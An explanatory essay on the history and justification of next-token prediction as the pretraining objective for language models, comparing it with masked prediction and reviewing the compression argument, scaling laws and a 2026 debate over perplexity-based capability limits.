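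The researchers wrote that they were "very surprised". They believed that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step in their input, and suggested trying the same approach on video. Their evidence was thin, since it came from one kind of network and one carefully chosen set of texts, nearly all of which express an opinion. The results were weaker on long documents and on text unlike reviews, and OpenAI called the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear". The theorem about disentangled representations also applies here, since nothing guaranteed that sentiment would have its own unit, and the researchers used labels to find it.

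### What OpenAI's researchers expected in 2018

On 1 February 2018, four months before the first GPT paper, Sutskever gave a lecture at MIT, little of which was about language. A published summary, *Ilya Sutskever*, lists the main subjects as reinforcement learning, meta-learning (training a system to learn new tasks quickly) and self-play, in which agents improve by competing with one another. Sutskever suggested that a society of such agents might lead to general intelligence.

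In the questions afterwards, an audience member called the state of generative language models "pretty abysmal" and asked which research was most promising. Sutskever answered that simply scaling up existing models would "go surprisingly far". He thought a language model with a thousand layers would be "pretty amazing", but said the computing power for it was not yet available. He also thought something fundamental was missing, because models stop learning when their training ends.

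Sutskever predicted that bigger language models would be much better language models, and later models confirmed this. He didn't compare next-token prediction with other pretraining objectives, and he presented it as one promising direction among several.

Greg Brockman, another co-founder, later explained why Radford had been free to work on the idea. *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot* (Pressman, 2023) quotes Brockman as telling a conference that OpenAI liked Radford and was "very supportive of him to do whatever he wanted". Radford had described joining OpenAI in 2016 as similar to entering a graduate program. Brockman's remark gives no technical reason for preferring one objective to another, and if his account is accurate, OpenAI was backing Radford more than a particular objective. However, Brockman was speaking in 2023, after the outcome of the work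 was known.

In the GPT-1 paper, Radford and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear what type of optimization objectives are most effective" for learning representations that transfer to other tasks. Researchers had tried next-word prediction, translation and judging whether a passage is coherent, and each had performed best on different tasks.

"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" (2018) describes a 12-layer transformer pretrained by next-token prediction on more than 7,000 unpublished books. For each downstream task, the model was given an added output layer and fine-tuned on labelled examples. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. It scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where the previous best was 68.9.

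"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" tested what caused its improvement by removing or replacing parts of the method. Without pretraining, the average score on one set of tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. With an older type of network in place of the transformer, it fell to 69.1. These experiments are good evidence that pretraining helped and that the architecture mattered. They couldn't show that next-token prediction was the best pretraining objective, because none of them tried another one.

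In a side experiment in 2018, Radford and colleagues also tried the model on some tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The scores rose steadily during pretraining. They hypothesized that a model learns to perform such tasks because doing so helps it predict text, an idea that others later developed into an argument about compression.

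### Masked prediction takes the lead

In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer pretrained mainly by masked prediction, which hides some of the words and has the network predict them from the text on both sides of each gap. In GPT-1, each position has access only to the text before it, because otherwise the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it. In the sentence "He sat on the bank and fished", GPT-1's representation of "bank" therefore cannot draw on "fished".

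BERT's training procedure selects about 150 tokens in a passage of 1,000. It replaces 120 of these with a marker for a missing word, replaces 15 with random tokens, and leaves 15 unchanged. The network has to predict the original token at all 150 positions. The marker never occurs in ordinary use, so the random and unchanged tokens keep the network from relying on it. Any visible word might be one of the 150, so the network has to represent every word well.

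BERT's designers accepted a weaker training signal from each passage so that the model could use context on both sides of each token it predicts. Only 15 percent of the positions contribute to the loss, whereas in next-token prediction almost every position does.

In 2018 BERT, which was trained with masked prediction, beat GPT-1, which was trained with next-token prediction, on GLUE. BERT also set a record on SQuAD, in which a system finds the answer to a question within a given passage. In such tasks the system receives the whole text at once and returns a label or a short extract, so it doesn't need to write and benefits greatly from reading in both directions. Anyone choosing between the two objectives by their results at the end of 2018 would reasonably have picked masked prediction.

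BERT had a second objective, next-sentence prediction. The network received two stretches of text and was trained to predict whether the second followed the first in the original document. BERT's designers tested the model with and without this objective and found that it helped. The teams that later developed SpanBERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT found that it did not.

The ALBERT paper explained why BERT's next-sentence prediction task helped so little. The false pairs came from different documents, so a network could usually spot them by topic, which masked prediction had already taught it to recognize. It could reject a paragraph about glaciers followed by one about income tax without knowing how an argument runs from one sentence to the next. ALBERT used a harder task, in which the network sees two consecutive passages from one document and decides whether they are in the right order.

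Experiments on training objectives can mislead even careful teams. BERT's designers tested next-sentence prediction, and the result misled them about its value. RoBERTa's designers found that BERT had also had too little training. They dropped next-sentence prediction, changed the hidden words on each pass through the data, and trained for longer on about ten times as much text. These changes improved the results while masked prediction stayed in place, so some earlier differences between objectives may have been due to differences in training budget.

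Other teams kept working on the objective. Google's T5, released in October 2019, was trained to fill in short runs of hidden words. Given "The ferry [blank] harbour at nine [blank] morning", the model has to write "leaves the" for the first blank and "every" for the second, without being told how many words are missing. Runs averaging three tokens worked best, while the share of text hidden made little difference. The largest T5 model set records on several tests, but it was about 30 times the size of BERT and RoBERTa, so it's unclear from the records how much the new objective contributed.

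ELECTRA, published in March 2020, addressed the weak training signal. A small network replaces some words with plausible alternatives, so "The nurse read the chart" might become "The nurse read the book". The main network then predicts whether each word is original, so every position counts toward the loss. ELECTRA's largest version matched RoBERTa with roughly a quarter of the computation. By the standards of 2018, this was a better objective than either of its predecessors. However, a network trained this way does not write text, which people would soon want models to do.

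### A different test

In *The Objective Wars*, one camp bet on improving the objective and the other on increasing scale. OpenAI kept next-token prediction, used a larger model and more data, and changed how it tested the result.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1. They trained it on some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. Then they tested it "zero-shot", without training or changing it for the task. To get a summary, they gave it a news article followed by "TL;DR:", a common online label for summaries, and used the text it wrote next.

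"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 paper on GPT-2, gave a mathematical argument for expecting next-token prediction to teach a model tasks such as translation. Suppose a line of training text contains an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. Training only for translation would compute the loss on the French words. Next-token prediction computes the same loss on those words, and on the rest of the line as well. A model that predicts every token as well as possible therefore predicts the French words as well as possible, so the best solution to the broad objective is also a best solution to the narrow one.

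Radford and colleagues called this a "slightly toy setting" and said the difficulty was getting close enough to the best solution in practice. The French in their own data illustrates this difficulty. They had filtered out non-English pages, so only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. If a model's loss on that French fell by 1, its average loss would fall by only 0.00025. The rare hazards in the driving example carried little weight for the same reason.

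GPT-2's results were mixed. It beat earlier systems on 7 of 8 tests of language modelling, the task it was trained for. On questions about a passage it scored 55, while a fine-tuned system based on BERT was approaching the human score of 89. Its summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. It correctly answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions. Radford and colleagues considered its performance "far from use-able" for practical purposes, but performance improved steadily with the size of the model.

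In early 2019, the strongest supporters of next-token prediction did not claim that it had overtaken its rival, the objective used to train BERT, and thought it might still lose on the established tests. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", which introduced GPT-2, described plans to fine-tune the model on those tests. According to the paper, it was unclear whether GPT-2's extra size and data would make up for the weakness of reading in only one direction, which BERT had exposed.

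In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published work on scaling laws, reporting that the loss on fresh text falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computation grow, and that details of the architecture matter much less. Developers could now estimate how much a larger model would lower the next-token loss before paying to train it, which made scale a safer investment. They still could not tell from these results which abilities a lower loss would bring, or whether a different training objective would have worked better.

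GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It was large enough that people could describe a task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and often get a useful answer without fine-tuning. Nothing in this period made masked models worse at classifying text or finding answers in a passage. What changed was the use that people cared about most, and BERT was badly suited to the new one because it produces only as many tokens as it receives. (Diffusion language models have since found a way to generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds.)

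### A controlled comparison in 2022

This history doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the GPT models also differed from BERT and T5 in architecture, size and data. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, training six large models on 168 billion tokens of the same web text with similar amounts of computation.

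The models had three architectures. In a causal decoder, the design used for GPT, each token has access only to earlier ones. A non-causal decoder reads the prompt in both directions and then writes from left to right. In an encoder-decoder, the design used for T5, one part reads the input in both directions and another writes the output. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, but they required comparable computation because each part of an encoder-decoder handles only some of the tokens.

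Wang and colleagues trained two models of each architecture, one by a form of next-token prediction and the other by T5's version of masked prediction. In next-token prediction, every token contributed to the causal decoder's loss. The other two architectures read an opening portion of each text in both directions and predicted only the rest, so on average half the tokens contributed. Under masked prediction, about 18 percent of tokens contributed. The researchers had every model process the same amount of text and counted a smaller share of contributing tokens as a disadvantage of the objective.

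Straight after pretraining, they tested the three next-token models on two collections of tasks, using prompts alone. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Tasks | Random guessing | Encoder-decoder | Non-causal decoder | Causal decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 32.9 | 39.9 | 43.5 | **44.2** |
| T0 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.8 | **42.4** |

The causal decoder ranked first, in line with common practice, though no model did much better than chance on the second collection. The table omits the masked models because masked prediction alone does not produce a model that responds usefully to prompts, as early versions of these models had confirmed. Next-token prediction therefore came out best at this stage partly because the comparison left out masked prediction.

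Wang and colleagues then trained all six models on another 13 billion tokens from many different tasks written as prompts, a step called multitask fine-tuning. This reversed the order, making the masked encoder-decoder the best model on both collections, by a large margin on the T0 tasks, and the masked non-causal decoder a close second on the EleutherAI tasks.

Masked prediction did not help every architecture. After fine-tuning, the two worst models were the causal decoder trained with masked prediction and the encoder-decoder trained with next-token prediction. A causal decoder reads even its input in one direction, so masked prediction probably gave it a weaker training signal without the full benefit of two-sided context. Comparing the objectives without considering the architecture would therefore have been misleading.

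The choice of tasks also affected the ranking. The causal decoder did much better on the EleutherAI tasks that were not in the T0 collection, and much of its advantage came from LAMBADA, where predicting the last word of a passage is a form of next-token prediction. The prompts in the EleutherAI collection came from the GPT-3 paper and had been adjusted by hand to suit GPT-3, while volunteers had written the T0 prompts to sound natural.

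Developers now fine-tune almost every chatbot on instructions, which is closer to the setting where masked prediction did best, yet they have stayed with next-token prediction. One reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that a fine-tuned encoder-decoder may be unsuitable for much of the open-ended writing that causal decoders do well. Their tests mostly measured accuracy on questions with definite answers. Given the same results, a company selling a writing assistant could sensibly choose a different objective from one selling a document classifier.

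### Changing the objective partway

Wang and colleagues also tested converting a model from one objective to the other. They took the non-causal decoder trained by masked prediction and continued its training by next-token prediction, changing only which tokens were visible at each position. After another 105 billion tokens, it reached the loss that a new model would reach after 168 billion, so conversion was 1.6 times as fast as training a new model.

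The opposite conversion, from next-token prediction to masked prediction, was 3.3 times as fast as training from scratch. A causal decoder trained on next-token prediction needed only about 51 billion further tokens to match a non-causal decoder trained on masked prediction from the start. After multitask fine-tuning, the converted model also did clearly better than one that had continued next-token prediction for the same number of extra tokens. A team that began with next-token prediction could have both kinds of model for about 1.3 times the compute needed to train one.

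This makes the original choice less consequential. If masked prediction had remained the more useful objective after 2020, the developers of GPT-style models could have switched to it and kept much of their investment. What the network learns under one objective is evidently useful under the other. But both objectives used the same kind of text, and switching to one that needs quite different data might preserve much less of that investment.

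### Encoders in 2025 and 2026

Masked prediction remains the usual way to train encoders, which turn a text into a set of numbers for uses such as search and classification. Recently, some large models first trained with next-token prediction have scored highest on tests of these uses. They were also bigger than ordinary encoders and trained on more data, so the reason for their success was unclear.

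Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) removed these differences in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same sequence of samples, up to 100 billion tokens. They then ran more than 15,000 rounds of fine-tuning and testing, with several learning rates and random seeds for each model and task.

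Masked prediction usually did better, most clearly on answering questions about a passage. For search, its advantage shrank as the models grew. For labelling individual words, such as picking out the names of people and places, next-token prediction did equally well and was ahead at one of the three sizes. So the better objective depended on the use, even among encoders of the same size trained on the same text. The best share of words to hide also depended on the task and the size of the model, whereas in the T5 experiments it had hardly mattered.

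The better objective also depended on the amount of training. Next-token prediction led for about the first 24 billion tokens on classification and question answering, and for about twice as many on search, before masked prediction caught up. Models trained with next-token prediction were also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning. A team with little text in its language might therefore prefer next-token prediction even for an encoder.

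Combining next-token and masked prediction gave the best results. With the same total computation, models that spent the first quarter of training on next-token prediction and the rest on masked prediction reliably beat models that used only masked prediction. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues continued training finished models with masked prediction, a model first trained on next-token prediction improved more than one trained on masked prediction from the start.

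Switching objectives does not always work so well. In a 2025 study, Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders on up to 1.7 trillion tokens, then continued training each with the other's objective. After 50 billion more tokens, the converted models still did worse than models trained with the new objective from the start. The amount of extra training may partly explain the difference from Wang and colleagues' result, since it was only about 3 percent of the original training, compared with about 30 percent for Wang and colleagues' faster conversion.

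Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, took encoders already trained by masked prediction and trained them further on medical text. They switched some models to next-token prediction for most of this additional training, then back to masked prediction for a short final phase. The other models used masked prediction throughout, with the same data and computation.

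The temporary switch raised average scores on eight French medical tasks by 2.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. On 11 English tasks the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points, and models that had never switched did better on several of them. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the English encoders had less left to learn because their original pretraining probably included medical text.

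They traced the French benefit to the lower layers of the network, which process the text first. The benefit disappeared when they froze the first 8 of 22 layers during the next-token phase, but remained when they froze 7 middle layers instead. The changes in the lower layers also persisted after a return to masked prediction, even when it lasted as long as the next-token phase. The finished encoder reads in both directions and never has to predict the next token, so a designer who chose its objective only by how closely it resembled the intended use would have missed the better training method.

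## The arguments given afterwards for next-token prediction

By late 2020, developers had a practical reason to use next-token prediction, because GPT-3 worked. Most explanations of why the objective should work came later, and several would support other objectives equally well.

### Optimizing one thing and wanting another

In 2023 Sutskever lectured on unsupervised learning at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He began with supervised learning, where a low training loss on enough examples guarantees a low loss on new examples from the same distribution. He knew of no similar guarantee for unsupervised learning. "You optimize one objective but you care about another objective," he said, and he found it mysterious that optimizing the first should help with the second.

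Next-token prediction can't always help, because a model trained this way on random noise learns nothing useful for any task. An explanation of why it helps therefore has to assume something about the data.

Sutskever's first example of an unsupervised method that has to work was distribution matching. Suppose a designer has many English sentences and many French ones, but no translations between them. The designer looks for a function that turns the English sentences into sentences distributed like the French ones. Sentences are long and varied, so few functions meet this condition, and a correct translation should be among them. People solve substitution ciphers similarly, by looking for the letter substitution that makes a message look like ordinary English. The method fails if the data are too symmetrical. In a long record of fair coin flips, swapping heads and tails leaves the distribution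 unchanged, just as mixing two factors did in the theorem about disentangled representations.

Sutskever called this setting a little artificial, and it never became the main way to train models. To explain pretraining he turned to compression.

### Compressing two datasets together

Every predictor can serve as a compressor. If a model gives a token probability p, a coding scheme can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. The total for a text is its summed next-token loss, measured in bits instead of nats. At a loss of 0.69 nats per token, a million tokens take about a million bits. Every compressor can also serve as a predictor, because giving some continuations shorter codes amounts to assigning them higher probabilities.

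Let X be a large unlabelled dataset and Y the data for the task that the designer cares about. If C stands for the size of the compressed file, a good compressor satisfies

> C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y) + a small constant.

The amount saved by compressing two datasets, X and Y, together measures the structure they share. Suppose X is a million random bits and Y is the same sequence with every 0 and 1 swapped. Compressed separately, they take two million bits, but together they take one million plus a short instruction to swap the digits. If Y were an independent random sequence, compressing them together would save nothing.

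*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post that reconstructs the lecture, applies this to labelled tasks. One can store a set of labels as a model that predicts them and a list of corrections. Without a model, the labels for 10,000 film reviews, half of them favourable, need 10,000 bits. A network pretrained on reviews might have 4,096 units, one of which gives the right label 92 percent of the time. Naming that unit takes 12 bits, a threshold for it might take 20 more, and the corrections take about 0.4 bits per review, for a total of about 4,050 bits. A network trained from scratch on the labels might predict them just as well, but the description would have to include its parameters, which could number in the millions.

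Sutskever used "regret" to mean the gap between how much an algorithm has learned about Y from X and the most that any algorithm could have learned. If regret is low, no other algorithm could have got much more out of the same data, but the algorithm may still fail because X may contain nothing relevant to Y.

### From the ideal compressor to a trained network

The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset, K(X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No compressor can shorten the dataset much further than this. A compressed copy of X, joined to the routine that decompresses it, is itself a program that outputs X, so K(X) is at most their combined length plus a constant. The conditional version, K(Y|X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given access to X. A learner that found this program would, by definition, have almost no regret.

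Nobody can build that learner, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every dataset. Ordinary networks also couldn't take a whole pretraining dataset as an input. Sutskever got around the second problem with a known identity:

> K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), up to a term that grows only as the logarithm of K(X, Y).

The shortest program for both datasets together therefore uses close to the minimum number of bits for Y. A designer can combine all the data and compress it, which in practice means training one model to give the combined data a high probability. Sutskever ends by applying this argument to neural networks. A network is a circuit, circuits can carry out small programs, and gradient descent searches among them, so larger networks should come closer to the ideal compressor.

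| Step in the argument | Standing |
|---|---|
| Predictors yield compressors, and compressors yield predictors | Proved |
| No compressor beats the shortest program by more than the length of its own routine | Proved |
| The shortest joint program spends close to the minimum on Y | Proved, up to the logarithmic term |
| The unlabelled data share useful structure with the task | Assumption about the data |
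| Gradient descent finds programs close to the shortest | Analogy, with indirect support from experiments |

The evidence for the last step is that trained networks often do well on new data, which a needlessly complicated program probably would not. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* adds that gradient descent tends to favour smooth functions. It also notes that the number of parameters is a poor guide to complexity, since a huge network whose weights are all zero is equivalent to a program of a few bits. But preferring simple functions is much weaker than finding nearly the shortest program. The theory also ignores running time. A program of a few lines can factor any number by trying every possible divisor, but for a large number it would take longer than the age of the universe.

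A network may come close to the ideal without learning a particular task. Suppose the shortest joint program is 10 trillion bits long and a trained network gets within 0.1 percent of it, an excess of 10 billion bits. If the task consists of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, they contain at most 1,000 bits, so the network could get that close without having learned anything about them. The same problem applied to the few megabytes of French in GPT-2's training data.

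Compression is also, at most, an argument for a family of objectives that includes next-token prediction, rather than for next-token prediction alone. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words already known, and the product is the same whatever order the words are predicted in. An ideal model that predicted text from right to left would therefore compress it equally well. BERT's form of masked prediction is different because it predicts the hidden words separately, and so does not directly assign a probability to a whole passage.

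Sutskever's own evidence came from images. In 2020 OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next pixel of small pictures. As the predictions improved, so did a simple classifier that used the network's internal activity to name the object in the picture. The classifier reached 96.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and fine-tuning the whole network raised this to 99 percent. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the simple classifier came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time but didn't match them. Sutskever said the theory doesn't explain why such a simple classifier is sufficient. He also acknowledged that much of what GPT models do can be explained without the theory, since a model of Internet text will continue whatever pattern it is given.

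### Modelling what produced the text

Sutskever gave a less formal argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that good next-token prediction requires a model to "understand the underlying reality" behind the text. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and circumstances, so someone who understands these can predict the text better than someone who only knows which words tend to follow which. For example, a model that has learned some pharmacology will be better at completing a sentence about what a doctor prescribed to a patient with a penicillin allergy.

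The example shows that understanding lowers the loss, not that a low loss requires understanding. A model may also get the sentence right because it has seen many like it. GPT-4 had trouble with ciphers whose answers were unlikely text, which suggests that a model can predict very well overall while relying partly on what usually comes next. Inferring understanding from a low loss becomes safer as the loss approaches its minimum, but nobody knows what the minimum is for ordinary text.

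Patel asked whether a system trained to predict people could ever do more than match them. Sutskever thought it could. He suggested that a model prompted for what a person of exceptional insight would do might extrapolate the answer from what it had learned about ordinary people, even if no such person existed. The training loss does not measure this extrapolation, because nobody like that wrote any of the training text.

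Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The writer can choose the primes and multiply them, but predicting them from the product requires factoring. Similarly, researchers learn the results they report in a paper by running an experiment, but a model has to predict those results from the text that precedes them. Predicting text well can therefore require more ability than the people who wrote it had.

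This is correct, but the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is little evidence of what a model learns before it reaches perfection. One reply to Yudkowsky imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move beforehand in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time without learning anything about codes. The loss also gives very little weight to such cases. If the primes have 100 digits, guessing the first one digit by digit adds about 230 units of loss. One such line in 10 billion tokens raises the average by only 0.000000023, so a model can nearly always lower its loss more easily by improving other predictions. What a predictor has to learn also depends partly on the order in which people wrote things down. If the page had listed the primes before the product, prediction would have required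 only multiplication.

In August 2025 Beren Millidge set out the main objection to treating prediction as a route to unlimited ability. As a model's loss falls, it gets closer to the distribution of its training text, which is not the same as getting closer to the truth. Given the opening "The solution to alignment is", a good predictor would not write the solution even if it somehow contained the knowledge of how to make advanced AI safe, because text with that opening almost never includes a solution. Asking for a textbook from the year 2050 doesn't help much either, since on today's Internet such a request most likely comes from a discussion about how to prompt language models.

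At first, learning to predict text mostly means learning what is true, because most text about simple matters is roughly right. But where the text is wrong, a model has to learn the errors to predict it well. If 60 percent of the pages that answer a medical question repeat a myth, a perfect predictor gives the myth a probability of 60 percent, and any model that favours the correct answer has a higher loss. Kalai and colleagues analysed a different problem, in which models make errors even when the training text contains none. Millidge adds that many different accounts of the world can be consistent with the same text, so even ideal inference may leave a model uncertain about what produced it. Scientists do experiments to reduce this kind of uncertainty, but a model trained on a fixed body of text cannot.

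Yudkowsky and Millidge can both be right, because Yudkowsky's argument is about the abilities that prediction can reward and Millidge's is about what a trained predictor will write. Millidge accepts that models may contain knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its training text wherever someone can judge the results. OpenAI's recent models have produced new results in mathematics, which is strong evidence that systems that begin with next-token prediction aren't limited to human ability. Those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how far prediction alone would have gone.

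### A theorem about classification

In October 2020 Nikunj Saunshi, Sadhika Malladi and Sanjeev Arora published a proof that a low prediction loss helps with certain tasks. They start from the idea that people can often rewrite a classification task as a sentence to complete. For example, when the words "This film was" follow a film review, the next word is more likely to be "great" if the review was favourable and "awful" if it was not.

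They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities classifies passages well. Let τ be the classification loss this sum achieves, and let no weight be larger than B. Let ε be the amount by which the model's next-token loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Finally, let γ be a number such that every passage in the task is at least γ times as common in the pretraining text as in the task itself. Then a classifier of the same kind that uses the model's probabilities has

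> classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The proof starts from the fact that the excess loss ε equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, and multiplying that limit by B gives a limit on how much the weighted sum can change. Dividing by γ allows for the model's errors being concentrated on the passages that matter for the task.

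This answers Sutskever's puzzle for one class of tasks, since it connects the loss that designers lower to one they care about. But the bound is useful only when the model's loss is extremely close to the lowest possible. If film reviews make up one passage in 1,000, so that γ is 0.001, and B is 10, the loss must be within 0.00000005 of the lowest possible to keep the second term below 0.1. Real models do far better than the bound guarantees. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary text, so nobody can calculate ε for a real model and use the theorem to guarantee its performance.

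The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the task is natural, which amounts to assuming that a perfect predictor's output already contains the answer. That is plausible for the sentiment of a review but much less so for whether a contract is enforceable. The theorem also covers only the model's output probabilities. These are the same for all models that reach the lowest loss, so the theorem cannot explain the differences that Hong Liu and colleagues found after training such models further.

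The same three steps also prove the result for a model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, as long as training measures its error with the same logarithmic loss. BERT is trained this way, so its supporters could have used the theorem too.

### Predictable returns and the dispute over perplexity

Scaling laws give a more practical justification, because they let researchers predict how much more computation will lower the loss. In OpenAI's 2020 work, the loss was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computation lowered it by about 11 percent. An untested objective had no such curve, which alone was a good reason to stay with next-token prediction.

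The curves are a weaker reason to have chosen next-token prediction in the first place, because they came out two years after GPT-1 and a smooth curve for another objective would have been just as useful to a planner. They also forecast only the loss, so their value depends on how closely the loss is related to what people want from a model. That relationship became the subject of a public dispute in late 2026.

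The dispute concerned perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. The average itself is called the log-perplexity, so a log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, but is struck by how closely it tracks performance in practice.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI methods mostly harness what comes from "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. He proposed using perplexity to compare developers' progress and published OpenAI's figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking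 mathematics. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to go past them only once they understood their models better. His essay did not say where the first limit should be. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

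Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied to Pachocki's essay on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most obviously that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with each model's score on a general index of capability.

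| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but still scored well below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

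Kaplan also objects that if a limit depended on the figure, developers could change it through the mix of training data or the format of the test. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous kind of progress. Another problem is that the figure depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's losses on a file of code add up to 900. If its tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90, and if it splits the file into 1,200, the log-perplexity is 0.75. The model predicts the file equally well in both cases, but the difference is as large as the fall from GPT-4 to the model that began producing new mathematics. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this effect.

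Loss tracks ability among models that have had only pretraining. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that, across publicly available models, average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the models compressed new text better. The line can't continue forever, since scores can't fall much below chance or rise above 100 percent. Someone could also predict that scores will rise without knowing which abilities will appear. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

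Even the loss was hard for outsiders to forecast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on code from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This doesn't contradict scaling laws, which relate loss to computation rather than time. But OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used for each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the faster fall came from more computation or better methods.

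Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it first appears, since Pachocki asked for other measurements alongside perplexity and Kaplan uses loss in research. The loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and this is the most telling detail for the justification of next-token prediction. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. So for much of the time that developers kept the objective, the predictable returns that justified keeping it were not the main source of improvement.

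### What success can justify

GPT-3 and its successors showed that next-token prediction can produce a system that carries out written instructions, which a reasonable person could still doubt in 2018. We cannot infer from their success whether another objective would have done as well. Suppose one person believed that only next-token prediction could work, and another believed that some form of masked prediction would work too. Both expected next-token prediction to succeed, so only a trial of masked prediction could give either of them a reason to change their mind.

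No one ran a controlled trial of the training objectives at the scale of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The largest T5 model had 11 billion, and the controlled comparison by Wang and colleagues in 2022 stopped at the same size. In that comparison, the ranking of the objectives depended on whether the models were later fine-tuned. A trial today would be less informative than one in 2020, because engineers have since spent years adapting software, data and later training stages to next-token models.

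Survivorship bias makes the explanations look better than they are. Suppose ten groups each back a different research direction, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough. The probability that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. People will then ask a successful group how it knew, and few will ask the groups that failed, whose reasons may have been equally good. One example, from Sutskever's lecture, is distribution matching, which had a clearer mathematical guarantee than next-token prediction but is now little known.

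A good outcome is still some evidence about the decision. Suppose an observer thinks that OpenAI's bet had either a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of success, and considers the two equally likely. After seeing the bet succeed, the observer should think there is an 83 percent probability that the 50 percent figure was right. This is a reason to think that the bet was better than it looked, but not that the people who made it had grounds for thinking so, since a bet can have good odds without the bettor knowing it.

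Sutskever said that the compression argument came from work at OpenAI in 2016 and had strongly influenced his thinking, so it may have been part of his reasons at the time. But the GPT-1 paper, which he co-wrote, said it was unclear which objectives were most effective, and it did not argue for next-token prediction over the alternatives.

One way to test an explanation given afterwards is to ask whether people could have offered it if masked prediction had won. Most of the arguments above would have needed little change. Filling a gap in a text also requires some understanding of what produced it, the theorem about classification carries over, and people would have welcomed a smooth scaling curve for any objective. Two advantages are specific to next-token prediction. It provides a fuller training signal, and the trained model can write text of any length without modification. Neither requires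 a theory of compression to explain, and OpenAI could have cited both in 2018.

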